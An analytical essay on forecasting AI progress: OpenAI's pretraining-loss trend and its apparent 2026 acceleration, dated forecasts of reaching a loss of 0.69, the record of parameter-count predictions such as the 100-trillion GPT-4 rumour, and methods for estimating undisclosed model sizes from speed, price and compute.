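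L(t) = L(T) − 0.156·(t − T) after T.

The best fit puts the bend, T, in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit doesn't use OpenAI's unreleased model. Working backwards at the faster rate from a loss of 0.76 in late November gives about 0.88 at the bend.

A bent line will almost always fit better than a straight one, because it has four adjustable numbers instead of two. A commenter raises this objection in *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong discussion of METR's time horizons, pointing out that an extra parameter can always be used to match the last data point. The objection matters here because OpenAI's series is short. At least seven of the 13 models came out before 2026, so the steep line is fitted to six at most. Still, the loss fell by more than 0.1 in under a year after moving by a few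 hundredths in the previous three years, and noise is unlikely to explain that. The existence of a bend is much more certain than its date or the figure of 7.1.

It's also hard to tell a change of slope from a sudden jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew a similar METR chart of the capabilities of Anthropic's models and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fit the points quite well. This matters to forecasters because a jump in OpenAI's losses would be little help in predicting how fast they will fall next year.

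At the slow slope of 0.022 a year, the loss would fall by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, but it fell by 0.08 in the few months between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. The slow line therefore averages one quick drop and a long plateau, and OpenAI's pretraining may never have improved at a steady 0.022 a year.

### Why scaling laws suggest a slowdown

Standard scaling laws predict that if compute grows by the same factor every year, the loss falls by less each year. Under the formula L(C) = a·C^(−b) + c, where C is compute and c is the irreducible loss, the gap between the loss and c shrinks by the same fraction every year. If the gap starts at 0.40 and shrinks by 20% a year, the loss falls by 0.080 in the first year, 0.064 in the second and 0.051 in the third.

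If compute grows by a factor of g each year, the rate at which the loss falls is

fall per year = b · ln(g) · (L − c).

We can therefore work out how surprising the acceleration is without knowing c. The gap L − c was smaller in 2026 than before, so for the loss to fall seven times as fast, b·ln(g) must have become more than seven times as large. If b stayed the same and compute had been doubling every year before the bend, compute would then have had to grow by a factor of more than 2⁷ = 128 a year, or about 38 over the nine months from the bend to OpenAI's essay.

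No company builds data centres that quickly, but a better recipe also lowers loss, as more compute does, so the factor of 38 can include both better recipes and more compute. Forecasters often combine the two as "effective compute", the compute the old recipe would have needed to get the same result.

### Stalled pretraining and a catch-up

gw thinks the explanation is mostly mundane. OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, which gw regards as common knowledge, while its researchers went on finding improvements. The backlog then came out all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. That is right around the bend in METR's chart.

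gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the pretraining behind GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest training runs last three or four months, so OpenAI had time to fix its problems, apply the accumulated research and then scale up, perhaps in several overlapping steps, on computing capacity it already had. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for not including it.

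A catch-up could produce most or all of the bend without anything unusual happening in 2026. For example, if research made training three times as efficient in each of the two stalled years, and OpenAI then used four times as much compute, effective compute would rise by a factor of 3 × 3 × 4 = 36. These factors are hypothetical but fairly ordinary.

OpenAI's account is similar. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to automation. He is in a better position to know than anyone outside the company, but a footnote without numbers is weak evidence.

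### More compute or better algorithms?

OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, so it doesn't show whether the improvement came mainly from more compute or from better algorithms. The difference matters for a forecast because the next fall in loss would depend on when OpenAI gets more hardware in the first case, and on whether researchers can keep finding better algorithms in the second. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the chart as evidence that pretraining can still improve, but would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP. On that plot, models that had only received more compute would lie further along the old curve, and models with a better training recipe would lie below it.

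Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes how a company could separate the effect of a larger training run from that of a better recipe. In his hypothetical example, the company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. It then uses the scaling curve for the 2025 recipe to calculate that matching the new model with that recipe would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP. Effective compute has therefore risen tenfold, with a factor of 3 from the larger run and the remaining factor of about 3.3 from the better recipe.

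This calculation overstates the recipe's contribution if some of its improvements only help in large runs. To check, the company can train the 2026 recipe with the 2025 amount of compute. In Davidson's example, the old recipe would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, so the new recipe is 2.5 times as efficient at the old scale. The earlier figure of 3.3 is higher only because the company also scaled up. Effects like this could have made OpenAI's catch-up more sudden, since improvements its researchers found during the stall may have helped little until the runs got bigger.

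Anthropic's experience suggests that a developer can make strong models without enormous training runs. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used much less. That limit is only about 60 times the compute of Magic's largest model. But the disclosure isn't direct evidence about OpenAI, whose training compute remains secret.

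### Help from AI

AI systems may also be doing part of the research. Pachocki writes that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's most recent models, and that an avalanche of pretraining discoveries could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

AI help probably didn't cause the bend in February, because new algorithms take time to reach a finished model. dprkay guesses that this takes three to six months for pretraining, in which case a tool that researchers started using in January 2026 would affect losses between April and July at the earliest. AI help could explain why the loss kept falling quickly later in the year. It is also the best reason to expect a fast decline to continue once OpenAI has used up its backlog.

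### Could the bend be a measurement artefact?

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of OpenAI's chart comes from the way the company measured loss. Zvi doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out data. A small sample makes the level of the loss uncertain, but it has less effect on the differences between models, because every model is tested on the same easy and hard passages.

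OpenAI switched to the o200k tokenizer with GPT-4o and may not have corrected the losses for the change. If the new tokens cover 2% more code on average, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.886 with the old tokenizer, and its improvement on GPT-4 would be 0.024 instead of 0.006.

A correction of this kind would make the slow period look less slow and lower METR's ratio from 7.1. It can't explain the fast period unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again in 2026. Microsoft's test makes another change less likely for the models up to its own, because Microsoft says its new model uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI's models and is directly comparable to them.

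The training data could matter more. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training text as an example of the dull work that still improves pretraining. Increasing that share will lower the loss on code, but may not lower it as much on novels or medical papers. OpenAI has strong commercial reasons to train on more code. So the bend may be partly specific to code. If it is, the models did improve at predicting code, but a similar chart for general text would show a gentler fall.

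OpenAI's models might also have been trained on text resembling the test, since files in one company's codebase tend to have a lot in common. Microsoft's result is some evidence against this. Its model had a loss of 0.819, well below anything OpenAI had before 2026, so a leak isn't needed to explain losses that low unless Microsoft also trained on OpenAI's code.

The catch-up explanation fits the evidence best. It accounts for both the long plateau and the sudden fall, agrees with what OpenAI's executives have said, and doesn't require an implausible rate of growth. It implies that the fast slope was partly a one-off.

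### When will OpenAI reach a loss of 0.69?

Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when the log-perplexity enters a window of about 0.68 to 0.70, so forecasters have a reason to ask when it will reach the middle. Taking 0.76 on 22 November 2026 as the starting point, the loss has another 0.07 to fall. At METR's fast slope this takes

0.07 / 0.156 = 0.45 years,

or about five and a half months, which gives early May 2027. At the slow slope it takes

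0.07 / 0.022 = 3.2 years,

which gives January 2030. Using the top or bottom of Pachocki's window moves the fast forecast by only about three weeks in either direction. Rounding matters even less, because a true starting loss of 0.755 or 0.765 changes it by 12 days.

Both forecasts assume a straight line, whereas scaling laws imply that the fall should slow down. To allow for this, a forecaster can assume that each year removes a constant fraction of the remaining gap. The middle of the fast stretch is at a loss of about 0.82, where the loss was falling by 0.156 a year. With an irreducible loss of c, the gap was therefore shrinking at a rate of 0.156/(0.82 − c) a year, and the time needed is

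time = ln[(0.76 − c)/(0.69 − c)] × (0.82 − c)/0.156.

If c is 0.60, for example, this comes to ln(0.16/0.09) × 0.22/0.156 = 0.81 years. Outsiders don't know the exponent b, but it cancels. They don't know c either, so the table tries several values. It also includes the average slope since GPT-4, based on the loss falling from 0.91 to 0.76 in 3.7 years, or 0.041 a year. That slope is reasonable for someone who believes gw's explanation, because it averages over both the stall and the catch-up.

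| Assumption | Time from 0.76 to 0.69 | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| Fast slope continues in a straight line | 5.4 months | early May 2027 |
| Same pace, slowing towards a floor of 0.50 | 7.7 months | mid-July 2027 |
| Same pace, slowing towards a floor of 0.60 | 9.7 months | mid-September 2027 |
| Same pace, slowing towards a floor of 0.65 | 13 months | late December 2027 |
| Average slope since GPT-4 | 1.7 years | August 2028 |
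| Slow slope returns | 3.2 years | January 2030 |

If the irreducible loss is 0.69 or higher, OpenAI will never reach a loss of 0.69. Pachocki's forecast of 0.68 to 0.70 suggests that he doesn't expect the irreducible loss to be that high.

The forecast depends far more on the assumed pace than on the shape of the curve. Slowing towards a floor adds two to eight months for the values in the table, while returning to the old slope adds almost three years. A median in the second half of 2027 seems reasonable, with a long tail beyond it. OpenAI can't use the same backlog twice, which is a reason to expect a pace slower than 0.156 a year. But the pace could be faster than the old slope, because that slope comes from a period when OpenAI's pretraining was apparently broken, and because AI now contributes to the research.

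OpenAI's best actual loss will also fall in steps, because it improves only when the company finishes a better base model. A smooth trend line could cross 0.69 in July while OpenAI's best finished model is at 0.72 and the next is still training. The forecast therefore depends on one or two training runs, and an outsider who learned when they would end could improve on every row of the table.

The dates would need careful resolution criteria too. METR's horizontal axis shows when models were released, and a company reaches a given loss some time before release. If gw is right that the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 came five or six months after March, OpenAI may have had a loss of 0.76 by September. On the fast slope, it would then reach 0.69 internally around February 2027, several months before it releases a model with that loss. Pachocki calls the code sample OpenAI's "current main evaluation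 dataset", so the company might replace it. A question about 0.69 should specify this sample, the current tokenizer, and how the question resolves if OpenAI stops publishing losses.

### Anthropic's and Microsoft's figures

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Zvi had predicted that it would probably have to wait until 14 December, when restrictions on what it could say after its stock market listing were due to end. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presented the curve in response to OpenAI's, which Pachocki had published to argue for common limits on development. Kaplan has reservations about using loss as a limit, but he calls it an excellent research tool that can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

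Anthropic's losses also fall over time, except between June 2024 and February 2025, when Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet came out with almost identical losses. OpenAI's losses were mostly flat in the same period. The two companies might have hit the same obstacle, but Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-sized line, and Anthropic may have reused a base model.

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises Kaplan's warning about comparing the two curves. Each company measures loss on its own code, so readers can compare the slopes but not the levels. Even the slopes need some care. If one company's tokens are 10% shorter, its losses will be 10% lower for equally good predictions, and so will the yearly fall. Percentage changes avoid this particular problem, and so do the dates at which the curves bend.

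Microsoft's 0.819 is the exception, because it can be compared directly with OpenAI's losses. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, reported it for a model called MAI-2 Base soon after OpenAI's essay. Microsoft had access to OpenAI's test code and permission to publish the result. On METR's fitted line, OpenAI's losses passed 0.819 around early July 2026, so MAI-2 Base was between four and five months behind OpenAI's trend when the essay appeared. The same calculation can't be done for Anthropic.

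### How bits per byte would help

Suleyman suggests that companies might need to report bits per byte. To convert a loss in natural logarithms, divide it by ln 2, or 0.693, and by the average number of bytes in a token:

bits per byte = loss per token / (0.693 × bytes per token).

Suppose two companies test their models on the same code. Company A has a loss of 0.80 per token with tokens that average 4.0 bytes, and company B has a loss of 0.72 per token with tokens that average 3.4 bytes. In bits per byte, A scores 0.80/(0.693 × 4.0) = 0.289 and B scores 0.72/(0.693 × 3.4) = 0.306. A's model is therefore the better predictor by about 6%, even though B's loss per token is 10% lower.

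This comparison works only if both companies use the same text. Magic's largest model scored 0.194 bits per byte on Magic's private code. For OpenAI's loss of 0.76 to equal that, its tokens would have to average 5.7 bytes, which is long for code. With 4-byte tokens, OpenAI's figure is 0.274 bits per byte. It is more likely that Magic's code is easier to predict than that Magic has overtaken OpenAI.

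A common test text is harder to arrange than a common unit. A public text will probably end up in somebody's training data, and a company's rivals can't normally see its private text. Suleyman calls Microsoft's access to OpenAI's data a special case and says that comparisons between companies will need different test sets. An outside evaluator could keep a private collection and run every company's base model on it. The collection would need several kinds of text to compare the models fairly, because companies train on different data. A collection made up only of code, for example, would favour the company that had trained on the most code.

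## How well have forecasts of parameter counts done?

Parameter counts looked easy to forecast in 2020, because OpenAI's GPT models had grown more than tenfold with each release. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in 2018, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019 and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, but leaks after the launch put it at about 1.8 trillion. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) uses that figure without qualification, and it is the best one available for scoring forecasts.

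### Extending the trend

From GPT-1 to GPT-3 the count grew about 1,500-fold in two years. Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip company Cerebras, gave a similar rate in August 2021, when VentureBeat (2021) quoted him saying that models had become 1,000 times larger in two years. Suppose a forecaster had expected this to continue for the 2.8 years between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The forecast would have been

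175 billion × 1000^(2.8/2) ≈ 2.8 quadrillion parameters,

which is about 1,500 times too many. A quick check against the available hardware would have ruled it out. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, training a model that large on only as much text as GPT-3 takes 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 230 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

Even a dataset much larger than three models from one company doesn't give a reliable trend. In *Machine learning model sizes and the parameter gap*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) analysed 237 notable systems going back to the 1950s. Model sizes doubled about every 40 months until about 2018, then every 4 months. But from 2020 there were many models below 20 billion parameters, many above 70 billion and very few in between. When Villalobos and colleagues fitted the two groups separately, they found that the smaller models doubled in size every 8 months and the very large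 ones weren't growing.

They had two main explanations for this gap. The first was that training a model with more than 20 billion parameters requires different ways of dividing the work among chips, and a developer who pays to adopt them may as well train a much larger model. The second was that GPT-3 was far ahead of all other models, so developers then built either the cheapest model that could beat GPT-3 or the cheapest that could beat the other models.

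A forecaster in mid-2022 could have applied any of these growth rates to GPT-3:

| Trend | Growth | Forecast for March 2023 | Compared with 1.8 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 to GPT-3 | 1,000-fold every two years | 2.8 quadrillion | 1,500 times too high |
| All notable models since 2018 | doubling every 4 months | 59 trillion | 33 times too high |
| Models below the gap | doubling every 8 months | 3.2 trillion | 1.8 times too high |
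| Models above the gap | none | 175 billion | 10 times too low |

The forecast in the third row comes close, but partly by luck. It applies the growth rate of models with under 20 billion parameters to one with 175 billion, and nobody had a strong reason to do that in advance. The fits were also loose, with a model's date accounting for less than a third of the variation in size across the whole post-2018 dataset.

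### The 100-trillion rumour

The most famous forecast of GPT-4's size also came from Feldman. In August 2021 Cerebras announced a cluster of its chips that could run a model with up to 120 trillion parameters. In Wired's *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*, Feldman told Will Knight, "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters," and added that it wouldn't be ready for several years. Feldman was selling hardware for models of about that size, and he acknowledged that no such model existed yet. Cerebras had tested the cluster with synthetic parameters.

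Alberto Romero, who writes about AI, turned the remark into a headline the next month. His article stated flatly that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters, and it got about 100,000 views, mostly from Google searches. He later described this in *GPT-4*, an apology in The Algorithmic Bridge for his part in spreading the claim. He now thinks Feldman's "several years" should have made him suspicious, because it didn't fit the release date people expected for GPT-4. Feldman may have had a later model in mind.

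Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied the claim almost at once in an online question session for about 250 people, mostly LessWrong readers. He asked them not to publish what he said, but someone posted a summary, then removed it at his request. The Decoder's *OpenAI* reported from that summary that GPT-4 probably wouldn't be much larger than GPT-3, though it would need far more computing power, and that OpenAI wasn't aiming for 100 trillion parameters. Romero published a correction in April 2022, which got twice as many views as the original article.

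The correction made little difference. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, people shared pictures of a small dot labelled GPT-3 beside an enormous circle labelled GPT-4, and two of these pictures got 5 million views on Twitter. In January 2023 an interviewer asked Altman about the number, and Futurism reports that he called it "complete bullshit". The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors* reports that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, posted a parody of the picture.

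If the leaks are right, the rumour was 56 times too high and Altman's denial was closer but still a poor guide to GPT-4's total size. GPT-4 would have about ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, which most people would call much larger. Altman also said that GPT-4 would handle only text, but it accepts images too. OpenAI's plans may have changed after he spoke, since GPT-4 didn't finish training until August 2022. Or he may have been thinking of active parameters. In one version of the leak, GPT-4 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 222 billion of its parameters for each token, only a quarter more than GPT-3.

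### What forecasters expected for GPT-4

Metaculus forecasters did much better than the rumour. On the question *How many parameters will GPT-4 have (if it is released)*, the median forecast from 110 of them was 3.6 trillion, twice the leaked figure. Their 50% interval, from 1.4 to 8.9 trillion, contains the leaked figure. They gave only a 2.4% chance to anything above 50 trillion, so most of them evidently didn't believe Feldman.

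A second question, by RyanBeck, opened on 29 December 2022 and closed two years later, when its 70 forecasters had a median of 1.765 trillion parameters. That forecast deserves less credit than the first question's, even though it looks more accurate. GPT-4 had been out for almost two years by then and a leaked figure of 1.76 trillion had spread widely online, so the forecasters were probably repeating it. Both questions resolved as ambiguous, so none of the 180 forecasts was scored.

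Stephen McAleese tried a more principled method in *GPT-4 Predictions*, posted on LessWrong a month before the launch. He estimated the training compute by assuming that OpenAI had used between 2,000 and 15,000 Nvidia A100 chips for one to six months, which gave a median of 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 18 times GPT-3's compute. From the Chinchilla paper's tables, he got a compute-optimal size of between 175 and 280 billion parameters for that budget. Altman's remark that GPT-4 wouldn't be much bigger than GPT-3 seemed to confirm this, and McAleese used 175 billion in his calculations.

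That is a tenth of the leaked figure. *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4* compares the forecast's compute estimate with Epoch AI's, which is about four times higher. The difference in compute explains only a small part of the error. With Epoch AI's figure of 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same tables give about 300 billion parameters, which is still only a sixth of the leaked figure.

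The rest of the gap probably comes from his assumption that GPT-4 was dense. Training compute depends on the active parameters, and a developer can add experts without using more of them on each token. The corrected forecast of 300 billion is not far from the rumoured 222 billion active parameters. A forecaster who knows the compute can therefore make a reasonable guess at the active count, but needs to know something about the design to forecast the total.

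### Questions about GPT-5 and the largest model

People kept asking about size even though the GPT-4 questions had failed. Manifold's traders bet on three versions of the question for GPT-5. The market on whether it has over 1 trillion parameters stood at 87% with 51 traders, *Will GPT-5 have fewer parameters than GPT-4?* at 28% with 109 traders, and *Will GPT-5 have over 100 trillion parameters?* at 15% with 14 traders.

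If GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, these prices imply a 13% chance that GPT-5 has less than 1 trillion, 15% for 1 to 1.8 trillion, 57% for 1.8 to 100 trillion and 15% for more than 100 trillion. The 15% for more than 100 trillion is far too high. Erdil calculated that a 100-trillion-parameter model could be served for about $3,000 per million output tokens, and OpenAI charged $10 for GPT-5. But traders have little reason to correct the price, because anyone who bets against such a large model may have to wait until 2030 to be paid, and might never be.

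One trader asked whether the market's comparison with GPT-4 would ever resolve, and another replied that details might leak. Someone also asked whether GPT-4.5 counted as the successor. The market's creator has since deleted their account.

A question about the largest model of any kind is easier to resolve, because whoever trains a record-breaking model tends to announce it. The 203 forecasters on Metaculus' question about a 100-trillion-parameter model were giving it a 90% chance when it resolved Yes. This supports the trend less than it seems to, because the model didn't have to be a language model or one that anyone would want to use.

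The probability on the stricter version, Metaculus' *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters* (2023), fell from 28% to 15% as the number of forecasters grew from 35 to 70. Traders in Manifold's *An AI model with 100 trillion parameters exists* worried about the same loophole. One asked whether 1,400 copies of an existing open model, merged and briefly trained, would count, and the creator said yes if the total reached 100 trillion. The creator also had a sensible plan to poll researchers at the top AI companies if a model's size was undisclosed.

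The oldest question still open is Metaculus' *How many billions of parameters will the largest machine learning model trained* (2020), which asks about models trained before 2030. It opened on 4 June 2020, a week after OpenAI presented GPT-3. The median forecast from its 51 forecasters is about 1 quadrillion parameters, and at one point their 50% interval ran from 180 trillion to 8 quadrillion. If the record is the 100 trillion that settled the other question, reaching the median would take a tenfold increase. The largest language model that any developer says it is training has 10 trillion parameters, so reaching the median from there would take a hundredfold increase in three years. The forecast is therefore plausible for a very large experimental model, but not for a chatbot.

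### Why the trend broke

In April 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out, Meyer (2023) reported Altman's view that the era of ever-larger models was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways. Altman was right for a while. In December 2024, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion, which would be only a fraction of GPT-4's count. If sizes had kept growing as they did between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the leading models would by then have had about four times as many parameters as GPT-4. Erdil's estimates are guesses from the models' prices and speeds, and he thought the one for GPT-4o could easily be off by a factor of two.

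One cause was the switch from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's, which favoured more text over more parameters. Erdil points out that this switch could happen only once. After developers had rebalanced their models, the optimal model size under the same scaling laws again grew with compute.

The cost of serving users has been a longer-lasting reason to keep models small. A developer pays for training once but pays for every token the model produces afterwards. Demand jumped after ChatGPT and GPT-4, so it became worthwhile to train a small model on far more text than the Chinchilla formula recommends. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3 70B with much more compute than Llama 2 70B without making it larger. Developers also used distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and Erdil thinks both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were trained this way.

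Reasoning models made serving costs matter even more. If a model writes ten tokens of reasoning for every token the user sees, the developer pays for eleven tokens and the user waits for all of them. Developers had also begun to use compute to generate training text, which let them spend more on training without adding parameters.

The other big change was the move to mixture-of-experts models, which made "size" ambiguous. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. It has nine times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses less than a third as many per token, so it needs about 98 billion operations per token, compared with GPT-3's 350 billion. Size and computation are now only loosely connected. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, notes that the model is more than twice as large as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, yet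 according to NVIDIA's description it needs only 27% as many operations per token with a million tokens of context.

A large total still requires a lot of memory, because the developer has to keep all the parameters there. Willison lists the DeepSeek-V4-Pro download at 865 GB. But memory limits the total much less tightly than arithmetic limited the size of dense models, which explains how sizes could start rising again.

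### Sizes since 2025

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so the best evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and count.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (not open, for comparison) | 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion |
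| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| Trinity Large | January 2026 | 400 billion | 13 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | roughly 50 billion or more |

The last figure is an estimate. Kimi's announcement gives the total parameter count and the number of experts the model activates, 16 of 896. If nearly all the parameters are in the experts, the active experts contain 2.8 trillion × 16/896 = 50 billion parameters, plus whatever parts the model uses for every token. Not every developer is trying to build larger models. Trinity Large, which Raschka (2026) describes in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* as the flagship of the American start-up Arcee AI, is no bigger than Llama was in 2024.

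The total parameter count of the largest open model grew about sevenfold in the two years from Llama 3.1 405B to Kimi K3, or 2.6 times a year. That is close to the 2.3 times a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and far below the 32 times a year before GPT-3. So total parameters, at least among open models, are again growing at roughly the rate seen between GPT-3 and GPT-4, while active parameters are well below their 2024 peak.

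These sizes are public, so forecasts of them can be scored. Manifold's *Weights in largest open-weight AI model before July 2026?* (2025), opened in November 2025, excludes useless models, such as random numbers uploaded to set a record. Traders gave an 82% chance that the largest model would have at least 1.5 trillion parameters, 65% for at least 2 trillion, 54% for at least 2.5 trillion and 46% for at least 3 trillion. The implied median is about 2.75 trillion.

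The answer was 1.6 trillion parameters. Reuters' *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals* reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shared the lead in China until Kimi K3 appeared in mid-July. Moonshot announced Kimi K3, whose size almost exactly matched the median forecast, about two weeks after the deadline. The market had only three traders, so the result provides little evidence about crowds in general, but it illustrates how a good forecast of size can still be wrong about timing.

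Press reports before a launch can also be roughly right. In March 2026 a trader on Manifold cited several outlets that expected DeepSeek V4 to be a "trillion-parameter" model. It had 1.6 trillion parameters, so the reports had the right order of magnitude, unlike the 100-trillion rumour.

If the parameter count of the largest open model keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, it will be a little over 7 trillion in July 2027. That forecast needs a wide interval because very few companies set these records. Moonshot says that its models held the record for nine of the twelve months before Kimi K3. Reuters reported in July that MiniMax, a rival, was planning a model with 2.7 trillion parameters, about the same size as Kimi K3.

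### Announced sizes: the case of Grok

Elon Musk is the main exception to the leading American developers' secrecy about parameter counts. In November 2025 he told investors that Grok 5, the next major model from his company xAI, would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* gave early 2026 as the launch date.

An outsider might reasonably have forecast that the leading Grok model in late 2026 would have 6 trillion parameters, but the models xAI released were much smaller. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reported in June that xAI had finished training a model with 1.5 trillion parameters, about three times as many as the model it then offered users. According to iProfesional's *Elon Musk anticipa que Grok 4.7 llegará en 10 días*, Grok 4.6 was built on a 1.5-trillion-parameter base and Grok 4.7 has 2.1 trillion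 parameters. The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals* reports that Musk said the larger model would be slightly slower to serve but would use its tokens more efficiently.

Even the sizes of finished Grok models are uncertain, and nobody outside xAI can check them. Musk's statement puts Grok 4 at 3 trillion parameters, but *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* lists 1.7 trillion. If the model xAI offered in June 2026 had only about 0.5 trillion, then either xAI switched to a much smaller model after Grok 4 or one of these figures is wrong.

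xAI hadn't released Grok 5 by 7 December 2026. In April, Musk said that xAI was training seven models, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) notes that he didn't specify which would become Grok 5. In November he expected it to overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* adds that even Grok 4.8 was still in post-training at the time. A forecaster should therefore treat an announced size as evidence of what a developer is attempting, and allow a good chance that the next release will be smaller.

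In December 2024, Erdil gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation, which he expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. Grok 3, released in February 2025, fits this forecast if Musk's figure of 3 trillion parameters is right, but OpenAI and Anthropic kept the sizes of their models secret, so nobody can score the forecast properly. Erdil also gave a 60% chance that frontier models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that generation appeared. Tenfold growth from Grok 3 would mean a 30-trillion-parameter model by early 2028, three times the size of the largest model Musk says xAI is training.

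## How can an undisclosed parameter count be estimated?

Outsiders can estimate an undisclosed parameter count from a model's generation speed, its price and its accuracy on questions about obscure facts. Occasionally the developer also reveals how much compute the training took. Speed, price and compute are mainly evidence about active parameters, while accuracy on obscure facts is evidence about total parameters. None of these estimates is reliable to better than about a factor of two, and some are much worse.

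### Speed

To produce a token, the chips that run a model have to read its active parameters from memory. The speed at which they can read therefore limits the model's size:

active parameters ≤ (chips × memory speed per chip) / (tokens per second × bytes per parameter).

Suppose a model generates 100 tokens a second on eight chips that each read 3.35 terabytes a second, and each parameter takes up one byte. Together the chips read 26.8 terabytes a second, or 268 gigabytes per token, so the model has at most about 270 billion active parameters.

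An outsider can measure only the 100 tokens a second and has to guess the rest. If each parameter takes up half a byte, the limit doubles to about 540 billion. Using more chips also raises the limit, but less than proportionally, because the chips have to exchange results over a network for each token. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) models this trade-off by searching over batch sizes and ways of dividing the work among chips for the highest speed at each cost per token. Providers can trade speed for lower cost, so a slow model isn't necessarily large.

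Speculative decoding raises the limit further. A small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, so the chips read the large model's parameters once for several tokens. Vladimir Nesov, in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, assumes this makes generation three times as fast. In the example, the chips would then need to read the parameters only 33 times a second, so the model could have about 800 billion active parameters.

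Outsiders don't know the batch size, so they can't be sure whether they are estimating active or total parameters. Providers save money by generating tokens for many users at once, so that each reading of the parameters serves all of them. In a mixture-of-experts model, different users' tokens need different experts. If each token chose 16 of Kimi K3's 896 experts at random, a batch of 64 would use about 68% of the experts and a batch of 256 about 99%. With the larger batch, the chips would read nearly the whole model at every step, and the 270 billion would be an upper limit on total parameters. The chips also spend time reading stored data about each user's conversation, so the true size is below the limit.

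Better hardware has made a model's speed a weaker guide to its parameter count. Nesov calculated that a model generating 80 tokens a second, with speculative decoding and half a byte per parameter, could have up to about 1.3 trillion total parameters on the Nvidia H100 systems of 2023 and 27 trillion on the GB200 racks of 2025. A fast model almost certainly had fewer than several trillion parameters in 2023 but could have ten trillion today.

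### Price

A model does about two operations per active parameter for each token, so its price also helps estimate its size. The price of input tokens, the text a user sends, is the better guide because, as Nesov explains, their cost depends mainly on active parameters, whereas the cost of the tokens a model writes also depends heavily on the length of the conversation.

He takes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which costs $5 per million input tokens, and assumes a gross margin of about 70%, which leaves a cost of $1.50. If a chip costs $2 an hour to run, can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, a dollar buys 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations and $1.50 buys 1.08 × 10¹⁸. Spread over a million tokens, this is 1.08 trillion operations per token, which implies 540 billion active parameters at two operations per parameter.

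The result depends heavily on the assumptions. With a margin of 50%, the same price implies 900 billion active parameters. With a margin of 70% but chips that reach 65% of their maximum speed, it implies about 880 billion. Outsiders can only guess a developer's margin and its chips' efficiency, and a company may change its prices for reasons unrelated to cost. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, puts the uncertainty of estimates from speed and price at more than a factor of two.

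### Training compute

If outsiders know the training compute C, they can use the rule C ≈ 6ND to estimate the number of active parameters N, provided they can guess the number of training tokens D. With the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N, so

C ≈ 120N², and N ≈ √(C/120).

For 10²⁶ FLOP, this gives about 0.9 trillion active parameters.

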